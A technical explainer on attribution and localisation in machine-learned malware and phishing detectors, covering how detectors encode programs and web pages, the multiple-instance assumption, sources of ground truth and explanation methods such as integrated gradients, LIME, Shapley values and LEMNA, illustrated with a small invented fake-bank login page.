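# Attribution and localisation in malware and phishing detectors

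## How malware and phishing detectors read their input

Malware is software written to damage a computer, take control of it or spy on its owner. Phishing uses a fake web page, usually a copy of a real company's, to trick people into entering passwords or card numbers. Security companies have long fought both with hand-written signatures and lists of known bad addresses, which tend to miss anything new. A learned detector is instead a model trained on a large collection of malicious and harmless examples. It computes a score for each file or page it receives and labels the input malicious if the score passes a threshold.

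That score applies to the whole file or page, but an analyst often wants to know which part is responsible. This question has two meanings. Attribution means finding the parts that moved the detector's score, while localisation means finding the parts that do the harm, whether or not the detector used them. A part can be a range of bytes, a function, an element of a web page or a piece of a graph. The two answers can differ, mostly because of what the detector takes in and what it discards.

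### Programs

The most direct way to give a program to a model is as a sequence of bytes. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) introduced MalConv, an early network that could process an entire Windows program of some two million bytes. MalConv turns each byte into a short learned vector, cuts the file into windows of 500 bytes and runs 128 learned filters over every window. It then keeps only each filter's strongest response anywhere in the file (global max-pooling). A file of two million bytes has 4,000 windows, and pooling reduces their responses to 128 numbers. The designers wanted position not to matter, because one can rearrange the contents of a Windows program in almost any order without changing what it does.

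Some byte-level detectors read only the beginning of a file. In *Bytes to Threats*, Eljamal and Hendawi (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and compared it with older designs on the first 50,000 bytes of each program, although some files in their collection were more than two million bytes long. Raising the limit to 200,000 bytes improved accuracy by about a third of a percentage point, so the shorter limit has little effect on detection. But if the harmful code starts at byte 60,000, no explanation of the 50,000-byte detector can point to it. Not all detectors need such a limit. *Malformer* (2026) describes a more memory-efficient relative of MalConv that handles programs of over 100 million bytes uncut.

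A second approach replaces the file with a fixed list of measurements. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) presents a public collection of 3.2 million files for testing detectors and describes each file with 2,568 numbers. These include counts of each byte value, fields from the file's headers, matches for 76 telltale strings or string patterns, details of the digital signature and 88 kinds of warning that arise when software tries to parse the file. Many of these numbers don't record a location in the file. Byte counts, for example, show how often each value occurs but not where, so even knowing exactly which numbers raised the score may not identify the part of the program responsible.

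Graphs keep more of the program's structure. Bilot, El Madhoun and colleagues (2023) describe the usual pipeline in *A Survey on Malware Detection with Graph Representation Learning*. A disassembler first translates the machine code back into readable instructions. A second tool groups these into basic blocks, which are runs of instructions with no jump inside, and draws an edge wherever the program could jump from one block to another. The result is a control-flow graph, in which an "if" in the source code typically becomes a block with two outgoing edges. In a function call graph, which is coarser, each node is a whole function and each edge is a call.

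All these inputs can come from static analysis, which examines a program without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the program in a closed environment and records what it does. This method copes better with disguised code, but it misses any behaviour the program did not show during the run.

### Web pages

*From Past to Present* (Tian, Yu et al., 2025) sorts detectors of malicious web addresses by their input: the address (URL), the page's HTML, its JavaScript, its appearance, or a mixture. A detector can compute features from the URL, such as its length, the number of subdomains and the age of the domain's registration. It can also identify a company's logo in a screenshot and compare the page's domain with the domains that company uses.

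The HTML arrives as text, and a browser turns it into a tree, the Document Object Model (DOM). In WHATWG's *DOM Standard*, the specification browser makers follow, every object in a tree has at most one parent and an ordered set of children, and the root is the object with no parent. For example, a fake login page for an invented bank, at bank-login.example, has five elements: a copied logo, a login form, a hidden script, a line of help text and a footer.

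```html
<body>
  <img src="logo.png">
  <form action="https://collector.example/" method="post">
    <input name="user">
    <input name="password" type="password">
    <button>Log in</button>
  </form>
  <script src="s.js"></script>
  <p>Forgotten your password? Call your branch.</p>
  <footer>Example Bank, all rights reserved</footer>
</body>
```

If we leave out the text itself, the DOM graph has nine nodes and eight edges:

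```
body
├── img          (copied logo)
├── form         (login form)
│   ├── input    (user name)
│   ├── input    (password)
│   └── button
├── script       (hidden script)
├── p            (help text)
└── footer
```

*&lt;form&gt; HTML form element*, an MDN reference page for web developers, describes the form's "action" attribute as "the URL that processes the form submission". Here that URL is on collector.example, a domain unrelated to the bank, so a visitor who presses the button sends a user name and password to strangers. Suppose also that the script, which displays nothing, copies the password as the visitor types it.

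The encoding determines how much of this reaches a detector. SpecularNet, the phishing detector in *Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (Song, Casas and Meo, 2026), keeps tags and attribute names but discards attribute values and all text. Its designers reason that values and text vary without limit, and that phishers copy the visible wording from the real site anyway. SpecularNet also attaches the page's own domain name to the root of the tree. The form becomes a node with "action" and "method" beneath it, but collector.example is discarded, so the bank's genuine login form could produce exactly the same nodes.

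*WebGuard++* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also takes in values and text, and compresses each node into 100 numbers. With this encoding, the foreign address can in principle affect the score.

### From a graph to one score

Both phishing detectors use a graph neural network (GNN), and so do many malware detectors that work on control-flow graphs. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, gave such models a common description while working on the properties of molecules. Each node starts with a vector, a list of numbers that describes it. In every round, each node collects its neighbours' vectors and combines them with its own into a new one. After the last round the network pools all the node vectors into a single vector and computes the output from that. Vasileiou, Jegelka and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on Generalization Theory for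 Graph Neural Networks*, set out a simple version in which both steps are sums. With the final output written as a score, it comes to this:

$$h_v^{(t)} = f_t\Big(h_v^{(t-1)},\ \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(t-1)}\Big), \qquad \text{score} = g\Big(\sum_{v} h_v^{(L)}\Big)$$

Here $h_v^{(t)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after $t$ rounds, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, $L$ is the number of rounds, and $f_t$ and $g$ are small trained networks.

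Location gets lost in two places, the first of which is message passing. On the fake bank page, information about the password field reaches the form in round one, the body in round two and the footer in round three. SpecularNet starts with three such rounds. By then the footer's vector contains some information about the password field, so a high value at the footer may not reflect anything about the footer itself.

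The second is pooling. As Gilmer and colleagues point out, the pooled result must not depend on the order of the nodes, since a graph has no first or last node. A sum meets that condition, but it does not record how much each node contributed. Suppose each node ends up with a single number instead of a vector. The total is 4 if the form has 4 and every other node has 0, if the footer has 4 and every other node has 0, or if four nodes have 1 each and the rest have 0. The function $g$ receives the same input in all three cases, so it must return the same score.

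Averaging, another common pooling method, also dilutes the signal. Song and colleagues report that the median web page has about 1,000 nodes, so one strongly suspicious node would get about a thousandth of the weight in the average. Tian and colleagues give this dilution as a reason for WebGuard++'s design, estimating that nodes indicating a threat make up less than 5% of a typical DOM graph.

The values from before pooling are still in memory while the detector runs. Anyone with access to them can see which nodes had large values in a GNN, or which window gave each filter its strongest response in MalConv. This is a useful clue for attribution, although message passing in a GNN has already mixed information between nodes.

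### One label for a whole file

Training labels give a detector little help in learning which part of a file is harmful, because they apply to the whole file. Joyce and colleagues took their labels from VirusTotal, which runs about 70 antivirus products on each file it receives. They called a file malicious if five or more unrelated products flagged it, and benign if none did in a scan at least 30 days after the file first appeared. They dropped the files in between. Many of the malicious files also have tags such as "ransomware" or "worm", but these too describe the whole file.

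In phishing data, too, the label applies to the whole page. SpecularNet's training set consists of 29,496 pages from OpenPhish, a feed of phishing addresses, and 29,951 from a ranking of popular websites. Each page's label came from its source, so nobody had to mark individual parts such as a form or script.

Whole-file labels are easy to get because antivirus products and phishing feeds already produce them. To label the parts, someone would have to reverse-engineer each program. At one hour per file, one analyst would need about 800 working years to get through the 1.6 million malicious programs and documents in EMBER2024's training and test sets.

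Raff and colleagues note that their network gets only one error signal per file, from which it must adjust its treatment of two million byte positions, whereas a translation model gets one for nearly every word. Any feature that separates malicious files from benign ones will reduce the error, whether or not it is related to the harm. In their earlier work, when the benign files came from a clean installation of Windows, models learned to recognise "from Microsoft" instead of "benign", and did badly on files from elsewhere. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the harm is called a shortcut.

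### Access and error rates

What an outsider can find out about a detector depends on access. With white-box access one has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how much the score would change if each input number changed very slightly. With black-box access one can only submit inputs and look at what comes back, sometimes a score and sometimes just a verdict. The company that trained a detector has white-box access, while a customer who uploads files to its online scanner usually has black-box access. Methods for scoring parts divide along this line, since some need gradients and others need only repeated queries. (Some authors use "black-box" more loosely, for any model whose decisions are hard to understand.)

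A detector's true-positive rate is the share of malicious inputs it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs it flags. Eljamal and Hendawi tested their detector on 17,211 malicious and 13,022 benign programs. It flagged 16,966 of the malicious programs, a true-positive rate of 98.6%, and 253 of the benign ones, a false-positive rate of 1.94%. Raising the detection threshold lowers both rates, so a fair comparison holds one fixed and reports the other. For instance, Tian and colleagues compare true-positive rates at false-positive rates of 0.1% and 0.01%.

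Such strict limits make sense because malware is rare in ordinary use. Suppose one file in a thousand is malicious and a company scans a million files. At the rates above, the detector would catch about 986 of the 1,000 malicious files and also flag some 19,400 harmless ones. Only about one alarm in twenty would be real, and somebody has to work out which. A pointer to the part of the file responsible for the alarm would save the most time at this step.

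The same detector's errors also cluster. Among files whose bytes look nearly random, as compressed or encrypted data does, it wrongly flagged 14.24% of the benign ones and missed only 0.08% of the malicious ones. It seems to treat compression itself as a sign of malware, which is a reasonable guess on this data, but many legitimate installers are compressed too.

### Two questions about one page

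Suppose three detectors correctly flag the fake bank page. The first matches the logo in a screenshot to the bank and finds that bank-login.example is not one of the bank's domains. Attribution for this detector should mark the logo, because without it the detector would not have matched the page to the bank or raised an alarm.

The second detector reads only tags and attribute names, as SpecularNet does. If its training pages included hundreds made from one phishing kit, a ready-made template for fake sites, and that kit always puts a footer directly after a paragraph, then attribution should mark the footer and the help text, which are both harmless. The third detector reads the attributes' values and has learned to compare the form's destination with the page's own domain, so attribution should mark the form.

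The localisation is the same all three times because it concerns the page, not the detector. It includes the form, which sends the password away, and the script, which copies it. Whether it also includes the logo, which deceives the visitor but takes nothing, depends on what counts as a malicious part. None of the three attributions includes the script, although an investigator would want to know about it.

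The mismatch can also make an explanation look better than it is. If a tool highlighted the login form as the reason for the second detector's alarm, an analyst would probably accept this explanation, since the form does steal passwords. The highlight would be correct, though incomplete, as localisation, but wrong as attribution, because the footer and the help text caused the alarm. The address that makes the form dangerous was never in the detector's input.

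## What makes one part of a file or page malicious

When people talk about "the malicious part" of a file or page, they may mean any of four things. Here is each of them on the fake bank page, assuming that the bank's real page has the same logo, help text and footer:

| Meaning | Definition | On the fake bank page |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful part | carries out or enables the harm | the login form and the hidden script |
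| Distinguishing part | occurs in this sample but not in benign ones | compared with the bank's real page, the form's address and the script |
| Relied-on part | moved the detector's score | the logo, the footer and help text, or the form, depending on the detector |
| Smallest removal | the least one can take out to leave the sample harmless | the two input fields |

Localisation looks for the part that does harm, while attribution looks for the part the detector relied on. The last row includes the user name and password boxes, even though almost every site with accounts has them, because without them the form has nothing to send and the script has nothing to copy. Deleting only the collector.example address wouldn't help, because the browser would then send the form to the page's own address, which the phisher also controls.

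Removing very little code can be enough to disable Android malware. Criminals often add malicious code to a popular app and publish the result, which researchers call a piggybacked app. According to *AndroZoo++* (2017), which presents a collection of millions of apps, a single method call generally connects the added code to the rest of the app. If nothing else triggers the added code, deleting that one ordinary-looking call disables all of it, even though every harmful instruction is still in the file.

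Which part distinguishes a malicious file or page depends on the benign samples it is compared with. A bank's logo copied onto a phishing page stands out among a thousand small business websites, but not beside the bank's real page. For *DeepReflect*, Downing, Mirsky and colleagues trained a neural network only on benign Windows programs and used it to highlight unfamiliar basic blocks in malware. They warn that if none of the benign programs used the internet, their tool would treat all networking code as suspicious. Unfamiliar code is a sensible place for an analyst to start reading, but it may be harmless.

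A relied-on part can be just as harmless. In *Explaining Classifiers Trained on Raw Hierarchical Multiple-Instance Data* (2022), Pevný, Lisý and colleagues searched for the smallest piece of an input that would get the same verdict on its own. One of their detectors read reports from a sandbox, the closed environment used in dynamic analysis. The reports they explained averaged about 99,000 nodes, yet the explanation was usually a single node, such as the time the sandbox machine started. The malicious and clean programs came from different periods, so the date revealed the label. The timestamp was a relied-on part and, in that collection, a distinguishing part too, but deleting it would have left the program as dangerous as before. The researchers normalised every time field and retrained the detector.

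The smallest change that produces a clean verdict is also easy to mistake for the smallest removal that would eliminate the threat. In *Nested Multiple Instance Learning in Modelling of HTTP network traffic*, Pevný and Dědič (2020) looked for infected computers in records of web traffic. To explain an alarm, they deleted the requests to one server at a time, always choosing the server whose removal lowered the score most, to turn the verdict from "infected" to "clean". They used this approximation because they expected that finding the smallest set is NP-complete, which would make an exact search impractical on large inputs. A clean verdict means that the detector no longer flags the traffic, but it doesn't establish whether the computer would be safe without those requests.

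### The multiple-instance assumption

Detectors learn from labels on whole files, so any conclusion about parts needs a rule that connects the two. The best-known rule comes from *Solving the Multiple-Instance Problem with Axis-Parallel Rectangles* (Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez, 1997), which set out to predict which molecules smell of musk. A molecule can twist into many shapes, and a test shows only whether the molecule is active, not which shape was responsible. The paper compares this to a locksmith who must work out what kind of key opens a supply room without trying the door, when the staff hand over whole key chains and don't say which key is the right one.

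In the vocabulary that grew out of this work, each key is an instance and each chain is a bag. A bag is positive if and only if it contains at least one positive instance. For malware, the bag is a file or page $X$ and the instances are its parts $x$:

$$Y(X) = 1 \iff \exists\, x \in X : y(x) = 1, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad Y(X) = \max_{x \in X} y(x)$$

Here $Y(X)$ is the label of the whole file or page, with 1 for malicious and 0 for benign, and $y(x)$ is the hidden label of a part. Foulds and Frank, in *A Review of Multi-Instance Learning Assumptions*, call this the standard assumption and point out that it is asymmetric. A benign label means that every part is benign, while a malicious label means only that at least one part is malicious. If the assumption holds, one benign page with 1,000 nodes supplies 1,000 correct node labels without further annotation.

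A detector can follow the same rule by scoring each part separately and taking the highest score as the score of the file. Researchers call the part with the highest score the witness, and it is a ready-made explanation of the file's score. The detector certainly relied on the witness, which is also harmful if the assumption is true and the detector is accurate. Raff and Holt (2023) argue in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning* that padding a malicious file with harmless content can't lower the maximum, so such a detector resists one common form of evasion.

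Many networks built for such problems don't follow the rule. Raff and Holt tested five prominent ones, including a graph neural network, and found that none of them follows it. They put an easy but misleading clue in artificial training data and reversed it in the test data, so that a network that had learned to rely on the clue did worse than chance. Some networks learned to label a bag positive unless it contained evidence that it was negative. A malware detector that works this way flags a file because it lacks evidence of being benign, so there is no part of the file for an explanation to highlight.

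A detector that follows the rule can still be bad at identifying which parts are malicious. *Multiple Instance Learning* (Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues, 2016), a survey of the field, explains that accuracy on bags is a poor guide to accuracy on instances. Finding one witness is enough to classify a malicious page correctly, so a detector that spots the login form gains nothing in training from also finding the script. On a benign page, one wrongly flagged node is enough to cause a false alarm. If a detector judges 99% of the nodes on benign pages correctly, and its errors fall evenly over pages of 1,000 nodes, each page has ten wrongly flagged nodes and the detector raises a false alarm on every page. Carbonneau and colleagues conclude from earlier comparisons that the best method for labelling bags is rarely the best for labelling instances.

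Security researchers have often used the bags of multiple instance learning without the rule that a malicious bag must contain at least one malicious item. For *Multiple Instance Learning for Malware Classification* (2017), Stiborek, Pevný and Rehák ran some 250,000 files in a sandbox and described each one as a bag of the resources it touched: files, registry keys, network addresses and the named locks that programs use to coordinate. They grouped more than seven million resource names into about 40,000 clusters, recorded which clusters each program touched and gave the result to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. It detected 95.4% of the malware in the test set, with a false-positive rate of 6.7%. But the forest classifies the whole pattern of resources, and no single resource has to be malicious. Most of the false alarms came from utilities such as TeamViewer,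 a remote-access program, which install themselves in system directories without any action by the user. Malware does that too, so this behaviour alone doesn't show whether a program is malicious.

### Harm between the parts, or outside them

The assumption fails most clearly on a perfect copy. Suppose a phisher copies the bank's page exactly, and the form's address is "/login", which a browser completes with the current page's domain. The real page is benign, so under the assumption every part of it has $y(x) = 0$. The fake page has the same parts, so its label must also be 0, yet it steals passwords. No labelling of the parts can be right about both pages, because the harm comes from the combination of the form and the domain.

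Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key, has the same problem in a less extreme form. It needs a routine that lists files and another that encrypts them, but a backup program has both. Foulds and Frank describe a similar difficulty with photographs: sand alone could be a desert and water alone could be an ocean, but a beach needs both. The corresponding rule for ransomware would be

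$$Y(X) = 1 \iff (\exists\, x \in X : x \text{ lists files}) \wedge (\exists\, x \in X : x \text{ encrypts})$$

This is better than the standard rule but would still flag the backup program. Whether a program is malicious depends on how its routines work together (whether the encrypted copies replace the originals) and who ends up with the key. Downing and colleagues had a milder version of this problem when they labelled functions in real malware. They could see that a function changed an entry in the Windows registry, but sometimes couldn't tell why, so they had to give the function a loose label.

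Sometimes each network request is normal, and only an unusual mix of requests reveals an infection. Pevný and Dědič note that a request to google.com may come from a person searching or from malware checking that it is online, and the two can look the same. Adware, which makes money by loading advertisements, may contact only legitimate servers.

A loader is a small program that downloads the real malware, its payload, later. The file an analyst receives contains code that fetches and runs another program, as any automatic updater does, but not the code that will encrypt the disk or steal the passwords. One can fairly call the fetching code harmful, because it enables the harm and removing it would make the file harmless. But the difference between the loader and an updater is what the server delivers, and the server's owner can change that at any time.

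A packed malicious program stores its harmful code in compressed or encrypted form, along with a short routine that restores it when the program runs. An explanation that marks the packed block may be correct, but the block can make up most of the file, and its bytes don't show which function does what. Downing and colleagues therefore unpack programs before analysing them. Their unpacking tool succeeded on 47,878 of 64,245 malicious files, so about a quarter were left out of the analysis.

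### Larger parts and more context

The assumption may still hold in these examples if the parts are larger. If a part includes both a login form and its domain, the copy on the fake page is malicious and the original is benign. For ransomware, a part could be a group of functions and the data that passes between them. A packed program can go through an unpacker first, and a sandbox may catch a loader's payload as it arrives. Treating the whole file as one part always makes the assumption true, by definition, but then the explanation can only point to the whole file.

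SpecularNet, a phishing detector that reads only tags and attribute names, attaches the domain to the root of the page's tree, so the smallest complete branch containing both the domain and the form is the entire page. If parts can instead be any combination of nodes, a page with 1,000 nodes has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. A single label for the page helps very little in choosing among them.

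Another option is to keep the parts small and add the domain to each one's description. This distinguishes the form from the bank's own form, but it also distinguishes every other part from its benign counterpart. "Help text at bank-login.example" never occurs on a benign page either, so a detector can reach the right verdict by using the help text as its witness. Message passing in a graph neural network has a similar effect because it mixes each node's description with those of its neighbours. More context makes the assumption easier to satisfy, but more parts can then satisfy it, including some harmless ones.

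Nested bags offer a compromise. *Discriminative models for multi-instance problems with tree-structure* (2017) treats a computer as a bag of servers and each server as a bag of connections, with labels only for the computer. Pevný and Dědič extend the hierarchy down to the pieces of each web address, so an analyst can choose the level of detail. This works well if malware contacts its own server, because all the traffic to that server is then one malicious part. For the adware that contacts only legitimate servers, the smallest clearly malicious unit may be all the computer's traffic over several minutes.

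One could also give up the assumption and let a model judge combinations directly. Carbonneau and colleagues report that these methods do better when the label depends on several instances together, but many of them can't label individual instances. So when harm comes from a combination of parts, the more accurate detectors also tend to be the least able to identify which parts are responsible.

### Where ground truth comes from

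To test whether a technique finds the harmful part, researchers need ground truth, an independent record of which parts are malicious. *MalLoc* (2025), which uses language models to locate malicious code in Android apps, calls the lack of such records for individual classes and methods a key obstacle. Researchers have four main substitutes, each of which distorts the result differently.

The most obvious way to decide which parts of a program are malicious is to have experts read the code. Downing and colleagues took three pieces of malware whose source code they had, marked the malicious functions, and then looked for those functions in the compiled programs by matching text strings and system calls. They failed to find between 14% and 30% of them, depending on the program, and counted the missing ones as benign, so a tool that correctly highlights one of these is scored as raising a false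 alarm. They also corrected some labels after looking into apparent false alarms. One "benign" function, for instance, turned out to erase the history of remote-desktop connections. These corrections make the labels more accurate but favour the tool under test, because a malicious function that both the experts and the tool overlooked is still labelled benign.

Expert reading is also slow, so the samples are small. *Explainable Android Malware Detection and Malicious Code Localization Using Graph Attention* (2025) examined 15 random test samples of each malware variant and checked the findings against the results of an existing analysis service, so it may have missed whatever the service missed. Source code is easier to read because it keeps names and comments. *MASCOT-Android* (2026) offers 1,093 human-reviewed samples of Android malware in source form, gathered partly through an automated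 search of GitHub, although malware posted there may not be typical of what criminals distribute.

Researchers who plant the malicious code themselves know exactly where it is, but they also decide what malicious code looks like and where it ends. *MalLoc* uses a purpose-written demonstration app with three malicious behaviours in 12 of its 165 methods. Pevný and colleagues did something similar with artificial data modelled on network scans, patient records and descriptions of molecules. A sample was positive if and only if it contained at least one complete planted piece, so the multiple-instance assumption was true by construction, with those pieces as the parts. Explanations can then be measured precisely, but a method that depends on the assumption gets an easier test than it would with real malware. Pevný and colleagues acknowledge that real data is messier and may allow several valid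 explanations.

Piggybacked apps allow a third approach, subtracting the original app from the altered one. Li, Li and colleagues (2017), in *On Locating Malicious Code in Piggybacked Android Apps*, call the original code the carrier, the added code the rider and the point that starts the rider the hook. They searched for pairs of apps by different authors that had the same package name, the same version of the Android development kit and at least 80% similar code, and built a benchmark from 500 such pairs. Subtraction takes little work and uses real malware. But it finds the distinguishing part of an app, and Li and colleagues treat all of that part as malicious even where only some of it does harm. In seven of the apps, the added code included an advertising package, com.google.ads. *AndroZoo++* notes that the rider can be much larger than the carrier, so a method could score well by marking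 most of the app. Subtraction can also miss a relation between rider and carrier, such as when the rider exploits a permission the carrier already had. And it works only for malware with an original to subtract, so the results may not carry over to malware written from scratch.

Sandbox traces are strong evidence of the behaviour they record, but like all dynamic analysis, they miss whatever didn't happen during the run. Stiborek and colleagues warn that a growing number of malware families detect the sandbox and hide their purpose or imitate something less serious. It can also be hard to tell whether a run reached the malicious code. *Stimulation and Detection of Android Repackaged Malware with Active Learning* (2018) uses trial and error because the nature and location of the grafted code vary from app to app and no record of them was available. Traces can also reveal the label a detector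 is meant to predict. *BEACON* (2025) uses shortened versions of 48,976 sandbox reports and leaves out matches with hand-written malware signatures, which could have inflated its results. Even a clean and complete trace may show only that the program encrypted a folder or contacted a server. Someone still has to connect that action to the code that performed it before the trace can serve as ground truth for a part of the file.

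## Attribution: scoring the parts that drove a decision

Attribution describes the detector by giving each part of the input a number. Unlike checking a localisation, it doesn't require an independent record of which parts are malicious, because anyone who has the detector can query it as often as they like. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution for a network $F$ and an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ as a list $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the score $F(x)$ relative to a baseline input $x'$. The baseline represents the absence of whatever the input contains, such as a black image or an empty file. How much a form on a web page added to the score, for example, is undefined until a baseline is chosen.

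### Gradients and integrated gradients

In a detector whose score is a weighted sum, each input $x_i$ contributes its weight times its value. A deep network has no fixed weight for each input, but close to $x$ the derivative $\partial F / \partial x_i$ plays the same role, so the simplest attribution is $x_i \cdot \partial F / \partial x_i$. With white-box access, a single backward pass computes it for every input.

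Scoring a part by its gradient goes wrong when the detector's score has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, although the whole score comes from it. A detector's score can level off in the same way when a file contains more signs of malware than are needed to flag it, since a small change to any one of them doesn't change the score.

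Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha, \qquad \sum_i a_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

In practice, one takes between 20 and 300 steps along the line, computes the gradient at each, averages the gradients and multiplies by the distance travelled. In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so $x$ gets its full credit of 1. The contributions add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's, a property called completeness and given by the second equation.

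Completeness fixes the total credit but not how it is divided among the inputs. Suppose a function returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give the first input all the credit, because the second was never the smaller one. Shapley values, another method, give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two "somewhat subjective", though they argued that their method was the only one of its kind to satisfy certain reasonable conditions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They prove uniqueness again under four different sets of conditions, but someone who rejects those conditions can still reject the split.

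Programs add a difficulty because nothing lies halfway between a byte and no byte, whereas a half-darkened photograph is still a photograph. Detectors such as MalConv represent each byte as a short vector, and the line from baseline to input runs through the space of these vectors. Nearly all the points on that line correspond to no possible file, so the attribution depends partly on how the detector responds to inputs that no file could produce.

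### LIME: fitting a simple model around one input

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs only black-box access. Applied to the fake bank page and its five parts, it works like this. Describe the page by five ones, one for each part. Make many variants by deleting random parts, which turns some of the ones into zeros. Submit every variant to the detector and record the score. Then fit a weighted sum to those scores, counting the variants that resemble the original page most heavily:

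$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{z} \pi(z)\Big(f(z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2, \qquad \text{with at most } K \text{ of the } w_i \text{ different from zero}$$

Here $z$ is a variant, $f(z)$ is the detector's score for it, $\pi(z)$ is a weight that shrinks with distance from the original, and $w_i$ is the attribution of part $i$. The limit $K$ keeps the explanation short enough to read. On a laptop of the time, processing 5,000 variants took under three seconds for a forest of 1,000 decision trees and about ten minutes for a large image network.

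Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of LIME. First, deleting parts of an input can't reveal a property of the whole. If a model calls photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, no single patch explains the decision. Second, if the detector's behaviour is far from a weighted sum even for inputs close to the original, no choice of weights will describe it well, though LIME can measure how poorly the sum fits and show that to the user.

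### Shapley values, and two detectors with the same explanation

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Start with an empty page, add the parts one at a time in some order, and credit each part with the change in score when it arrives. Then average over every possible order. With $v(S)$ for the score when only the parts in $S$ are present, and $P$ for the set of all $n$ parts, the attribution of part $i$ is

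$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) shows that Shapley values are the only attributions that add up to the score and have two further properties. Absent parts get zero, and if a detector changes so that a part adds at least as much as before to every combination of other parts, that part's attribution doesn't fall.

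Computing Shapley values exactly requires scoring every combination of parts. This is manageable for five parts, which have 32 combinations, but a page with 1,000 nodes has $2^{1000}$. Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's regression gives exactly the Shapley values for a particular choice of the weights $\pi(z)$, so one can estimate them from a sample of variants. One must also decide what a page "without" the form looks like. Lundberg and Lee fill the gap with what one would expect given the remaining parts, but they usually have to treat the parts as independent to make this computable. On real pages a password field nearly always comes with a form, so treating the two as independent produces some pages that nobody would write.

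Two hypothetical detectors respond only to the logo and the form on the fake bank page. Detector A raises the alarm only if both are present, while detector B raises it if either is present.

| Parts left on the page | Score from detector A | Score from detector B |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| logo only | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| form only | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The simplest attribution method is to remove one part from the full page and measure how far the score falls. For detector A, removing either part lowers the score by 0.8. A page with only the bank's logo scores 0.1, but an analyst who sees only the drops could easily conclude that each part is strong evidence by itself and write a rule that blocks any page with the logo. The two drops also add up to 1.6, twice the rise they are supposed to explain.

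Detector B relies only on the logo and the form, but removing just one of them does not lower the score, because the other is enough to keep it up. The analyst would wrongly conclude that the detector ignored both, and might search the footer and the help text for the real reason or dismiss the alarm as a mistake.

The Shapley value is 0.4 for each part under both detectors. With detector A, the part added second raises the score by the full 0.8, and with detector B the part added first does. There are two possible orders, so each part averages 0.4. The values correctly sum to 0.8, but they don't show the effect of deleting one part. Deleting the logo lowers detector A's score from 0.9 to 0.1 and leaves detector B's at 0.9. No version of the page scores 0.5 with either detector, but an analyst with only the Shapley values might conclude that each part contributed half the increase and that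 deleting one would lower the score to 0.5. The analyst would also think that the two detectors work alike.

The disagreement extends to the other methods. Detector A's score is $0.1 + 0.8\,lf$ and detector B's is $0.1 + 0.8\,(l + f - lf)$, where $l$ and $f$ are 1 if the logo and form are present and 0 if not. The gradients at the full page are 0.8 for each part under A and 0 under B, the same as the deletion scores. Integrated gradients from an empty page give 0.4 for each part under both detectors, the same as Shapley. LIME can agree with either result, depending on how it weights the four versions of the page. If all four count equally, LIME gives each part 0.4 under both detectors. As the versions nearest the original count for more, its results move towards 0.8 for A and 0 for B. So two people can run LIME on the same page and detector and report quite different numbers because of a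 weighting setting that neither considered.

One number per part can't show whether both parts were necessary or either would have been enough. In this example, combining the Shapley value with the effect of deleting a part does show this. The Shapley value is 0.4 in both cases, but if deleting one part lowers the score by 0.8, both parts were necessary, and if deleting it doesn't change the score, either would have been enough.

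### LEMNA: a method for security data

Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) argued in *LEMNA* that security data breaks two assumptions behind LIME. LIME assumes that the parts of an input are independent, but in machine code a byte's meaning depends on the bytes around it, and the recurrent networks popular at the time were designed to use that dependence. LIME also assumes that a detector behaves like a weighted sum near the input. They also thought that explanations must be more precise in security than in image recognition. People can still recognise an orange if the explanation of a photograph is slightly off at the edges, but one wrongly highlighted byte can change what an analyst thinks the code does.

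LEMNA creates variants in the same way as LIME, by blanking out random features, but fits a different model to the scores:

$$f(z) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\,(\beta_k \cdot z + \epsilon_k), \qquad \text{subject to } \sum_{j=2}^{M} |\beta_{kj} - \beta_{k(j-1)}| \le S \text{ for every } k$$

The left-hand formula is a mixture of $K$ linear models with shares $p_k$ and error terms $\epsilon_k$. Several linear models can follow a curved boundary more closely than one can. The right-hand constraint, the fused lasso, limits how much the weights of neighbouring features can differ, so the explanation tends to mark whole runs of bytes. In a product review, for instance, it should pick out "not worth the price" where LIME might pick out only "not". The fitting alternates between assigning each variant to one of the linear models and refitting each model to its variants. Once the fitting converges,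 LEMNA takes the linear model that fits best near the input and ranks the features by its weights.

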